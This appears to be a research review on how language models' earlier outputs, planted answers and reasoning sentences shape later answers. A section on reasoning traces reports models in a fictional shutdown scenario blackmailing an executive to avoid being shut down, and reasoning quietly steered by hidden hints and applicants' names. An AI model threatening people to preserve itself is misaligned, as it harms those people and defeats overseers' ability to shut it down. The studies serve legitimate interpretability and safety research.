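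These experiments involved people without a clinical disorder, whose fears may be easier to change. Similar improvement in two groups doesn't prove that precautions make no difference, since a small study can miss a moderate difference. But the results are easier to reconcile with Salkovskis's argument than they first appear, because precautions differ in what they keep a person from finding out. Sitting down would prevent a faint, so the woman couldn't learn whether she would have fainted standing up. Gloves don't stop a snake from striking, so someone wearing them can still see whether it does. They may also bring her close enough to look, whereas a person who refuses to enter the room, like the diner who never goes back, doesn't see what would happen.

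A person who has handled a snake only in gloves has learned how it behaves, but she may still believe that it would have bitten her bare hand. She can test that belief only by handling the snake without gloves.

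## Experiments that show language models their own earlier answers

Researchers can ask a language model a question, erase its answer from the context, and ask again, which a psychologist can't do with a person's memory. They keep the question the same, change the record of the model's earlier answer, and measure the next answer. They can hide the first answer, leave it in place, attribute it to someone else, or replace it with a planted answer, which is text they insert as if the model had written it.

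If a model does worse on a question when its context contains its earlier mistakes, the cause may be the added length, since models often become less accurate as their context grows. The model may also be copying whatever answer it sees, whoever gave it, or favouring an answer because the context marks it as the model's own. Researchers can test the effect of length by replacing the mistakes with correct answers or irrelevant text of the same length. They can show the model the same answer under someone else's name to tell whether it copies any answer or favours its own.

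Someone else's answer can be evidence, but a model's own answer to a short question usually contains only what the model could work out again, so seeing it should leave the model's confidence unchanged, as in the two-box game.

### A running sum with planted mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a task in which every step was easy. The context contained a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the user sent one word, and the model had to add the word's number to a running total and reply with the result. If the total was 40 and the next word was worth −12, the right reply was 28.

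All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Some of this drop in error-free runs would happen even if accuracy per turn never changed. A model that gets each turn right with probability p has a probability of p^t of completing t turns without a mistake. At 99% accuracy, it has an even chance of getting through 69 turns, but at 95% only about 14.

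However, the models got fewer individual turns right as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model changed the previous total by the right amount, so an early mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with planted totals, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the planted totals were correct, the models were less accurate than at turn 1 because the context was longer. Accuracy fell further when more of the totals were wrong, though the context stayed the same length. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model tends to continue in line with its own earlier output, including its errors.

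Larger models handled long histories well but were still prone to self-conditioning. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a large Qwen3) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the researchers planted more errors in it.

Self-conditioning makes sense for a program that learned to predict text. Suppose 95% of the people who keep running totals make mistakes in 1% of their entries, and the other 5% make mistakes in half of theirs. Before seeing any entries, a reader should expect a 3.5% chance that the next one is wrong. After seeing one mistake, the reader should be 72% sure that the writer is one of the careless people, and should expect a 37% chance of another mistake. This is a good forecast of what the person will write, but a model that follows it when writing its own totals will make mistakes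 it could have avoided. A planted mistake is also not evidence of how careful the model is, because the experimenters put it there.

Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that models' ability to learn a task from a few examples in their context may also lead them to pick up a pattern of mistakes. Copying one visible answer can't explain the result, since the right total keeps changing. But all the planted totals appeared as the model's own replies, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone else's mistakes would do as much harm.

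The researchers then tested Qwen3 reasoning models. These models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong.

### Hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested whether it matters whose answer a model sees. They asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, then asked again, either leaving the first answer in the context or replacing it with "xx". The second prompt also described advice from another language model and gave that model's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could make it agree with the first answer, disagree or give no answer.

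They worked out the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, after adjusting these to match how often it was right. They could then compare the model with an ideal observer that follows Bayes' theorem. Suppose the model is 80% confident in its first answer, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The ideal observer's confidence in the first answer becomes

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

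It should therefore keep the answer but be less confident in it. The table shows how far the main model, Gemma 3 12B, departed from the ideal on average. A positive number means the model was too confident in its first answer.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.001 | +0.210 |
| Agreed with the first answer | +0.051 | +0.090 |
| Disagreed with the first answer | −0.300 | +0.086 |

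The model's confidence was almost exactly right on average when it received no advice and could not see its first answer. When it could see that answer, its confidence was 0.21 too high and it never changed its mind, although it had no new information.

The model also gave far too much weight to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it 1.1 times as far. An ideal observer would ignore an adviser with 50% accuracy, no better than a coin toss, but when the prompt gave that figure, the model usually switched to the adviser's answer unless its initial confidence was above 0.77.

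These errors partly cancelled when the model saw both its own answer and opposing advice. Seeing its own answer raised its confidence too much, and the disagreement lowered it too much, so its average confidence was only 0.086 too high. That small average error doesn't mean the model was weighing the evidence well. It changed its mind in 39% of these cases, compared with 85% when its first answer was hidden.

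The researchers ran further experiments to find out why the visible answer had this effect. In one, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, a task it could do perfectly, but the researchers showed it the wrong number as its first answer. It abandoned this planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real, correct answers. So it was not blindly copying what it saw, though it kept about a quarter of the obvious mistakes.

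In another experiment, the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different language model of similar size. The model then changed its answer 33.2% of the time with the earlier answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, a difference small enough to be chance. In the main experiment, the corresponding rates were 13.1% and 32.5%. Seeing the earlier answer therefore made the model more likely to keep it only when the context marked that answer as the model's own.

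This is backwards. If a model is 75% confident in an answer, and a second model that is right 75% of the time independently gives the same one, the first model's confidence should rise to 90%. Models of similar size often make the same mistakes, so the real increase should be smaller, but the second model's answer is still better evidence than the first model repeating itself.

GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, also tended to keep an answer they could see. All of these models are now old, but in 2026 Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly found that assistant models were more confident in an answer marked as their own than in the same answer from a user.

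### Essays for and against Putin

A model's own text may also influence the opinions it states, even if it wrote the text on request. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write an essay praising or criticising Vladimir Putin, or a control essay. They then told the model that they were moving on to an unrelated task, and that it should set the essay aside and answer four questions about its true view of Putin, based on its broad knowledge.

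In their second study, with 900 runs, they copied the free-choice condition of experiments on cognitive dissonance. In some runs they told the model that it was free to choose which kind of essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful to them. In other runs they ordered it to write one kind.

GPT-4o rated Putin 0.95 standard deviations higher after writing an essay praising him on orders than after writing a control essay, and 1.24 higher after "freely" choosing to praise him. Critical essays lowered its ratings by 0.81 when the researchers ordered them and by 1.09 when the model had a choice. So most of the shift happened without any choice, and offering a choice increased it by about a third. Another language model rated the essays for quality, and differences in quality did not explain this increase.

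Lehr and colleagues accept that next-word prediction alone might make later text more likely to agree with an essay that precedes it. They argue that this effect can't explain why choice mattered, and conclude that GPT-4o shows a functional analogue of a human sense of self.

But prediction could also explain the effect of choice. People who volunteer to praise a politician probably like him more, on average, than people who write the same praise under orders. A model that has learned this from human writing should predict more favourable ratings after an apparently voluntary essay. Daryl Bem thought onlookers reason about other people this way, and a model doesn't need a self to make the same inference. The inference is still a poor one here, because the researchers had made it clear which essay they wanted.

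The comparison with people is also less secure than it looks. GPT-4o showed the effect of free choice that textbooks describe, but the several thousand students in Vaidis and colleagues' replication did not. Lehr and colleagues report effects much larger than any seen in people, but their measure divides the shift by the spread of the ratings. Ratings from repeated runs of one model can vary less than ratings from different people, which would make the same shift look larger.

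In a commentary, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues object that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can have extreme effects on a model's responses. The prompt that offered a free choice and the one that gave an order were worded differently, so the wording might explain the effect. Lehr's group answered in *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025) that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient, and that new data refute the commentary's claim about the evidence.

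A more informative test would use many wordings of both prompts and sometimes tell the model that another model had written the essay. If the essay then had the same influence, there would be little reason to explain the shift by a sense of self. The original experiments tested only GPT-4o, so they don't show whether a newer model would respond to being offered a choice.

### Learning from a failed attempt

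Developers often show a model an earlier attempt at a problem and ask it to do better. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested what happens when the earlier attempt is wrong. They gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, sometimes with one or two failed drafts. They told the models to check each draft before writing a new solution.

The drafts came from open-weight models that were among the best at each task, so most of the models were shown drafts that a different model had written. The researchers kept only problems that these models sometimes solved and sometimes got wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 13 such problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, with 16 attempts at each.

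| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

The newest and strongest models lost much less accuracy than the others. With one wrong draft, GPT-5's score fell by about 3 percentage points on average over four mathematics contests, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell by about 2. With so few problems, drops this small are hard to tell from chance. The researchers tested these models only on mathematics because of the cost. Wrong drafts also lowered the open-weight models' scores in other subjects. On a set of general knowledge and reasoning questions, for example, Qwen3-32B fell from 71% correct to 41% with one wrong draft and 22% with two.

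Giving some weight to a competent draft can be reasonable, and correct drafts generally improved the models' answers. The researchers chose only wrong drafts for the main test, so a model that trusted them at all was bound to lose accuracy. Cheng and colleagues did not compare the models with an ideal observer, so we can't determine from the drops in the table how much of this trust was excessive.

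A stricter test is to tell the model that the draft is wrong. Even when the prompt said this plainly and warned against copying the draft, the models did substantially worse on most of the tasks with a draft than without one. Knowing that the draft is wrong ought to help. On a question with four options, for example, ruling out one wrong option raises the success rate of a blind guess from a quarter to a third.

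The draft could also influence a model that had found the error itself. In attempts where they correctly judged the draft to be wrong, the Nemotron models largely recovered and sometimes did better than with no draft. In the same kind of attempt, GPT-OSS-20B got only 28.5% right on problems from the 2024 AIME, compared with 51.9% on the full set of problems with no draft. Selecting attempts with a correct judgment should, if anything, have raised its score.

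When models were shown wrong drafts in a puzzle called the Game of 24, they reused some of the drafts' structure. The player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, as in 1 × 2 × 3 × 4. Cheng and colleagues drew each solution as a tree of operations and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions that models wrote after seeing a wrong draft had trees closer to the draft's than solutions they wrote without one. This was also true when the models had correctly judged the draft to be wrong.

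The researchers also had GPT-OSS-20B revise its answer repeatedly, with its previous attempt in the context each time, and its accuracy gradually declined. When the model instead made separate attempts at each problem and the researchers took the most common answer, accuracy rose steadily with the number of attempts.

These results need not conflict with the latitude experiment, where an answer had no detectable effect when it was presented as another model's. A latitude answer was a single letter, whereas a draft sets out a whole way of solving the problem, so a model can borrow a step from it regardless of who wrote it.

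### The same wrong answer five times

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) compared mistakes suggested by a user with mistakes planted in the context as the model's own earlier answers. In one condition, the user said they thought a wrong answer was right. In the other, the context showed the user asking the same question several times and the model giving the same wrong answer each time. Nobody in these conversations pointed out the mistake.

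The researchers tested this on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 43 problems about shapes in space. Accuracy fell by an average of 39% when the user suggested a wrong answer and by 37% when it appeared as the model's own. On coding problems, five planted replies reduced accuracy by 36%, while a single wrong suggestion from the user reduced it by 45%. In these tasks, wrong answers presented as the models' own generally did not influence them more than wrong answers from a user.

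The result was the opposite for opinions. The researchers asked the models to answer yes or no to 56 controversial claims, then showed them the opposite of their usual answer. The models switched to that view in 28% of responses when it was presented as their own and in 18% when it was presented as the user's. Models newer than GPT-4o can therefore also change their stated opinions to match text labeled as theirs, though this experiment did not test the effect of choice.

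Nam and colleagues studied how repeating a planted answer affects seven smaller models, using 50 graduate-level science questions with four options each. They asked each question 50 times and measured the entropy of the answers, which is 2 if a model chooses all four options equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. For Gemma 2 9B, entropy was 0.86 with no planted answer, 0.46 after two copies of one, 0.20 after five and 0 after ten. The other six models also became much more consistent.

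The researchers describe this as rising confidence, but it shows only how predictable the answers were. A model that gives the same answer every time may still express doubt if someone asks how sure it is. The models also often settled on a wrong answer. On questions of this kind, after a model was shown ten copies of a wrong answer, that answer made up 75% to 99% of its errors, depending on the model. If the models had chosen among the three wrong options at random, the figure would have been about 33%.

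The researchers picked the wrong answers at random, so ten copies of an answer contained no more information than one. The models became more likely to repeat the answer, even though a user who keeps asking the same question might seem dissatisfied with it.

An earlier answer can also narrow later ones even when it contains no mistake. In 50 attempts at an open-ended question from a real user, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about 49 different replies on average, but only about 8 after being shown five copies of one of its own replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from about 42 to 18, and GPT-4.1 only from 48 to 46. Repeating a good answer is unhelpful when the user asks again because they want an alternative, though it does no harm to someone who needs only one.

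Training can reduce the harm. Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three small models on questions whose context contained planted mistakes. When they tested the models with more planted mistakes from earlier turns, accuracy was 43% higher than after the same training without the mistakes. But the models did not reliably get better at correcting their own real mistakes. A model may not know the answer to a question it really got wrong, while a planted mistake can mislead it on a question it could otherwise answer.

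### Deleting the model's past replies

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested whether users are better off when a model can't see its own earlier words, which might mislead it. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and had four models, including GPT-5.2, write the next reply with different parts of the conversation removed. GPT-5 then compared each reply with one written from the full conversation.

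Replacing each past reply with a one-sentence summary often produced better answers than keeping the full reply. Keeping only the latest exchange often worked as well as keeping everything. When the researchers removed all the model's replies but kept the user's messages, quality fell slightly in the main test. Removing the user's earlier messages as well made the answers much worse.

This is partly because people often change the subject or ask something that stands on its own. The researchers estimated that a model could answer 36% of later messages without seeing anything that came before. In those cases, past replies can only distract the model. In one conversation, a user asked for code that grouped data with a method called UMAP and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. When the model could see its earlier reply, it carried over a UMAP setting and introduced a bug. It wrote correct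 code when it couldn't see that reply.

Huang and colleagues call such cases context pollution. A language model acting as a judge found context pollution in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or about 14%. Most often, GPT-5.2 had carried on with an earlier task or assumption after the user asked for something else.

To test whether length was the cause, the researchers took the conversations that led to 96 of these replies and replaced the earlier assistant text with irrelevant passages of the same length. GPT-5.2 then wrote new replies, and the judge found no pollution in any of them. Length alone was evidently not enough to cause the problem. The result is weak evidence for anything more, because the irrelevant passages contained no earlier task or claim about the user's subject for the model to carry over. Some of the 96 problems might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered the original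 conversation again.

In one of these tests, the researchers inserted earlier replies that GPT-5.2 had not written. GPT-5.2 apologised for them as its own and described them as unrelated garbage. The historical replies in the main experiment also came from other chatbots, so the models saw text marked as theirs, but only some of it was text they might have written. When the researchers used each model's real replies instead, removing them often made little difference to quality.

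Deleting the model's past replies helped more in school mathematics problems that a simulated user revealed one piece at a time. In these conversations, models tend to guess at missing details and then keep relying on the guesses. Deletion restored part of the lost accuracy. It removed the guesses but nothing the model needed, because the user's messages contained all the facts in the problem. Deletion would be a bad idea if a past reply contained a result that took many steps to reach, or if the user asked the model to revise that reply.

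### Why thinking helps with sums but not with drafts

Thinking protected models from their past mistakes in the running-sum task, but reasoning models still did worse when shown failed drafts. Differences between the models can't fully explain this, because both groups of researchers tested Qwen3 reasoning models. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may teach reasoning models to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. If so, the results with failed drafts show that the effect of this training is limited.

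The tasks differed in how much they required models to look at earlier answers. In the running-sum task, the dictionary and all the words remained in the user's messages, so a model did not need its old totals. The chat format had also removed the chain of thought from earlier turns. Sinha and colleagues read what the models wrote while thinking and found no references to previous answers. Cheng and colleagues showed models a complete solution and told them to check it, so a model that followed the instruction had to work through the wrong reasoning before starting its own.

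The instruction to check the draft had mixed effects. After seeing a wrong draft, GPT-OSS-20B solved 42% of a set of contest problems without the instruction and 21% with it. On a set of science questions, however, Qwen3-32B scored 23% without the instruction and 34% with it. The instruction therefore explains some of the harm to GPT-OSS-20B, but it sometimes partly protected Qwen3-32B.

The difficulty of the problems may matter too. Each step of the sum was easy, whereas the draft experiment used problems that strong models often failed. A model may be more likely to copy a method it is shown when it has no reliable method of its own. However, Nam and colleagues found that a model's initial accuracy on a question poorly predicted its accuracy after seeing planted mistakes.

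Results from other reasoning models are consistent with this. Kumaran and colleagues found that o1-preview tended to keep its earlier answers about latitudes when it could see them. A model mostly has to recall a city's latitude, so thinking for longer may give it no independent way to check. In the experiments with repeated mistakes, Gemini 2.5 Pro could also think before answering but still lost accuracy.

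The most plausible explanation is that thinking helps when it leads a model to work out a new answer instead of relying on the old one. Two other results from the running-sum experiment support this. In models that did not think, removing the earlier turns reduced self-conditioning, and telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

Cheng and colleagues tried to train GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh when shown a wrong draft. In some training examples, the model first judged a draft to be wrong and then continued with a solution it had written without seeing the draft. In others, the draft was correct and the model was to reuse its answer. After this training, the model's accuracy with one wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on the 2024 AIME problems, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on the 2025 problems. It had scored about 52% on both sets with no draft. The training also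 made the model worse at using correct drafts.

The newest model in these experiments is Claude Sonnet 4.6, and developers have since released stronger ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost little accuracy when shown a single failed draft, which suggests that newer models may handle this better. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost accuracy after repeated mistakes, and GPT-5.2 carried over errors in ordinary conversations, so progress on one kind of misleading context may not extend to the others.

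## How early sentences affect the conclusion of a reasoning model

A reasoning model may write a hundred sentences before it answers, and it generates each one from text that includes all the earlier ones. An early sentence can therefore cause the conclusion, or it may only state a conclusion that the model would have reached without it.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, decide whether to interview applicants for an IT job. They found that some sentences in its reasoning influenced the decision, while others were only signs of it. When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the applicant 99% of the time, but writing this sentence hardly changed the decision because the earlier text had already led to it. Remarks that an applicant was overqualified came earlier and did push the model towards rejection.

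Researchers separate the two in three main ways. They can stop the model partway through and force it to answer, which shows what it would answer from the text so far. They can edit a sentence and let the model continue, which shows whether the edit changes what follows. Or they can resample, generating the rest of the text many times from a chosen point, with and without the sentence, and comparing the conclusions.

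### How early the answer settles

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off each chain of thought after each sentence in turn. At every cut they added a marker that ends the thinking, followed by the opening of an answer, so the model had to complete the answer immediately. This showed what the model would have answered at each point, starting before any reasoning.

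They used four kinds of task, in which the model had to choose among four options, give a number, write a search engine query, or pick a tool from a list. The forced answers often changed for a sentence or two and then changed back, so the researchers also counted changes in a smoothed record, which ignores a new answer until it has lasted several sentences.

Averaged across all tasks, Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model with four billion parameters, changed its answer on only 32% of questions. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average. Datta and colleagues conclude that much of a chain of thought explains a decision the model has already made. But the model's behavior varied widely between tasks.

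| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Questions on which the answer changed | The same, after smoothing | Share of the text written after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 41.4% | 33.0% | 35.7% |
| Number | 80.6% | 76.5% | 42.6% |
| Search query | 46.5% | 37.0% | 64.7% |
| Choice of tool | 2.3% | 1.2% | 41.3% |

The model nearly always picked the tool it would have picked without thinking, which pulls the average down. It changed its numerical answers about four times out of five. The other models tested, with up to 30 billion parameters, changed between 69% and 92% of theirs.

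Text that leaves the answer unchanged can still be useful. Someone who adds up a column of figures twice and gets the same total has checked the sum. If checks find a mistake 5% of the time, the other 95% will look redundant in a record of answers, although nobody could have known in advance which ones to skip.

Much of the redundancy can be predicted with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state. The probe was trained to predict whether the model's current answer would match its final one. On numerical questions, stopping the model when the probe's confidence was high enough cut the text by 41% and lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Stopping at random points cut the text by 47% but lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points. The model's internal state therefore contains a fairly good sign that its answer has settled, well before it stops writing.

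However, the same experiments show that the reasoning text improves the answers. When the researchers removed all of it, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 60 points on numerical questions and by 15 on multiple choice. If the answers had already been settled before the reasoning began, accuracy would not have fallen. The model's first forced answers to numerical questions were probably guesses, and it had to write out the steps to find the number, as with 408 in the multiplication example. On problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics contest, the answer changed in 73% of cases, and only 16% of the text came after the last change (33% after smoothing).

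### Which sentences change the outcome

A forced answer can also fail to reflect a decision about how to proceed. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which makes 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count.

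In its thirteenth sentence, the model set out to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. When the researchers had it continue from that sentence many times, it became much more likely to reach 19. Forcing an answer at that point did not show the improvement, because the model had chosen a better method but had not yet carried it out.

Bogdan and colleagues measured the effect of each sentence by resampling. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought. The chains averaged 144 sentences. At each sentence, the model wrote the rest of the chain 100 times with that sentence in place and 100 times without it, so that it had to write something else there.

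The replacement often repeats the same idea in different words, in which case it doesn't show what would have happened without the idea. The researchers therefore keep only the runs in which the replacement has a different meaning. They define the counterfactual importance of a sentence S as the difference between the final answers in those runs and the final answers in the runs that kept S:

Importance of S = Σ P(a given a different sentence) × ln [P(a given a different sentence) / P(a given S)]

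The sum runs over the possible final answers a. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 if the two sets of answers have the same distribution, and it grows as the distributions become more different.

Suppose that the model answers 19 in 80% of runs with the sentence and 20 in the rest. With a different sentence, it answers 19 in only 30% of runs and 20 in 70%. The importance is then

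0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.2) = 0.58

A sentence that leaves the percentages as they were has an importance of 0, however decisive it sounds.

Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and returned to earlier work, changed the outcome most, while sentences that recalled facts or did calculations changed it less. A smaller model showed a similar pattern. When the researchers instead forced the model to answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. Both results make sense, because a calculation supplies the number the model needs to answer immediately, but a model that has adopted the plan would usually have done the calculation anyway.

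The researchers also measured how writing one sentence changes the chance of another appearing later. In one attempt, the model was counting the 4s and 8s in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49 and got a total of 187. Writing this total made it 22 percentage points less likely to later check the fours in the hundreds place. Its count for the hundreds was correct, but a model that checks less after stating a result will also miss real mistakes. Later, remarking that the difference between its two counts seemed large made it 32 percentage points more likely to go through each step again, but its final answer was still wrong.

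In the binary problem, the model did correct itself. After calculating 19, it identified the conflict with its earlier answer of 20, checked the decimal value and the conversion, and worked out that it had counted a leading zero. The early answer was useful because the conflict prompted the check. The researchers confirmed this connection by blocking the model's access to the sentence where it decided to recheck the 20. This had an especially strong effect on the later sentences that identified and explained the conflict.

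These results come from problems with uncertain outcomes, where a single sentence can matter most. If a model solves a problem every time, no sentence can matter much by this measure. The model's steady choice of tools in Datta and colleagues' experiment is therefore compatible with some sentences having large effects in hard mathematics.

### Why edited sentences have less effect

Researchers often test whether a sentence matters by writing a new one and inserting it into the chain of thought. Planting an answer in an earlier turn of a conversation is a similar edit. Macar and colleagues compared inserted sentences with ones the model itself produced at the same point.

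They used a fictional scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant. It learns from the emails that it will be shut down and that the executive in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some by hand and took others from different models or from another run of the same model. For comparison, they had the model generate many next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

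The sentences from outside mostly had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. The ones the model generated in place had larger and more consistent effects, and some eliminated blackmail altogether. The researchers found the same difference in a whistleblowing scenario and when they inserted sentences at random positions instead of the most influential ones.

The immediate reaction to the inserted sentence differed less. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 25% to 28% of the sentences from outside and 11% of those it had generated in place. It changed its plan after 62% to 65% of the outside sentences and 67% of those generated in place. The new plan was not always better. After the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model considered telling the executive's colleagues about his behaviour.

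Identical text has the same effect whoever wrote it, so the difference must come from what the sentences say and how well they fit the surrounding text. A stock phrase such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this" can be out of place after a statement of fact, and in one run the model just went on to quote the email it had been discussing.

If an edit leaves the conclusion unchanged, that is weak evidence that the original sentence had no effect, since the model may have ignored a replacement that it would never have written there. But with resampling, a sentence that the model generates to express doubt may also suggest a particular alternative, and that alternative could be what changes the conclusion. The researchers matched the sentences for general meaning, which doesn't rule this out.

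### Stated reasons and hidden ones

Models in the blackmail scenario often wrote that they had to survive. Macar and colleagues wanted to find out whether these statements influenced the decision. Removing a sentence was not enough, because the model might express the same idea later. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the text, and called the number of rounds this took the sentence's resilience. They then calculated the sentence's importance using only runs in which the idea never came back.

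Statements about survival were the easiest kind to remove in all four models tested. They disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan, such as sending the executive a threatening email, had more effect. The researchers suggest that the survival statements were mostly rationalisations.

This shows that the sentences had little effect, but it doesn't rule out an effect from the wish to survive. The prompt still contained the emails about the shutdown and an instruction to consider what the model's situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals. A model could respond to the threat without writing about survival. Macar and colleagues accept that their evidence on self-preservation is not definitive, because they studied the text and not what happens inside the model.

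They also studied an influence that the model did not mention. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the model's chance of giving the suggested wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, they picked a chain of thought that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the hint.

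The researchers then copied the beginning of this chain of thought into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue it 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model reached the suggested answer, usually without a large jump at any one sentence. Hinted models also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that they reconsidered less. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", because the hint influences many small choices about what to recall and when to check.

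The sentences had an effect of their own, since the hint was no longer there. Nothing in the context showed that a hint had shaped them, and the model continued them as ordinary reasoning. This is a little like finding the slip of paper that says "box 1" without remembering that a stranger whispered the number. But the experiment doesn't prove that the original run depended on the same sentences. The hint was still in its context, so it might have reached the same answer without them.

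Macar and colleagues found similar evidence in the job applications. They compared the model's reasoning about identical résumés with names typical of Black women and white men. The model almost never gave ethnicity or gender as a reason, but the names changed which other points it raised. On average, differences in which kinds of sentence appeared statistically accounted for 77.5% of the names' effect on the model's decisions, though the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. A reader could find every sentence reasonable and still miss the bias, because it lay in which points the reasoning included.

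### Confidence gained by repetition

A model can also seem to become surer of a claim simply by repeating it. *The Signal Is in the Steps* (Just, Ko and Jia, 2025) describes a solution to a mathematics problem in which the value 177 appears three times, and looks at the probability the model gave to the last digit each time.

| Where 177 appears | Probability of the last digit |
|---|---|
| First calculation | 16.0% |
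| Verification step | 90.4% |
| Final answer | 99.99% |

A real check would justify greater confidence, but Just and colleagues attribute the rise to copying, because the number was already in the context when the model wrote it again. They show the effect more clearly with a false statement, "1+1 is 3, so the answer is 3". The first 3 had a probability of 4.9% and the second 97.7%, although no calculation could have supported it.

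97.7% is reasonable as a prediction of text, since anyone who has just written that 1 + 1 is 3 will probably give 3 as the answer. The model would not necessarily give 97.7% if someone asked it how likely it is that 1 + 1 is 3. The error occurs when a person or a program treats the predictability of the words as the probability that the claim is true. By the rule for self-generated evidence, a copied number has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change that probability.

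To see how common this is, Just and colleagues took about 800 solutions from each of three models and compared each word's probability given all the preceding text with its probability given only a short stretch of it. The full preceding text made words roughly twice as probable near the beginning of a solution and two to three times as probable near the end. Repetition probably explains only part of this increase, because the preceding text also contains definitions and results that later steps need.

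This matters when developers use the probabilities to choose training material, because a solution that repeats itself gets a high average score. When Just and colleagues chose solutions by the short-range probability of each step, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on them averaged 72.6% on mathematics tests, compared with 63.2% when they used the probability given the full text. The short-range method also has a limit: it can't detect that a step follows correctly from an earlier mistake.

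Another reason falling uncertainty is a poor sign of a correct answer is that uncertainty also falls when the answer is wrong. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) measured the uncertainty of five small models at each word as they solved school mathematics and logic problems. The decline was steeper and less steady in correct solutions than in incorrect ones.

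The researchers used such features to predict which solutions would be correct. On the mathematics problems, a randomly chosen correct solution received a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one 81% of the time in the best case, and up to 80% of the time when only the first 300 tokens were used. On the logic problems, the predictions for two of the models were close to chance.

A hard question could make a model both uncertain at the start and wrong at the end, whatever its first sentences say, so the early predictions don't prove that those sentences determine the outcome. To test whether they do, researchers would have to resample the early text while keeping the question the same.

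### The Martingale Score

If a model leans towards its first opinion, this should be visible in how its beliefs change. By the martingale rule, a rational reasoner's belief should stay the same on average. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this rule into a measure by fitting a line through many pairs of earlier and later beliefs:

Change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant + error

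The slope M is the Martingale Score. If it is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise compared with beliefs that start low. He et al. call this belief entrenchment.

With a score of 0.1 and a constant of −0.05, a belief of 0.8 rises on average to 0.83 in one step, while a belief of 0.3 falls to 0.28. Every belief's distance from 0.5 grows by 10% on average. If the same rule applied at each of five steps, the two beliefs would reach 0.98 and 0.18, and anyone who knew their starting values could have predicted the direction each would move.

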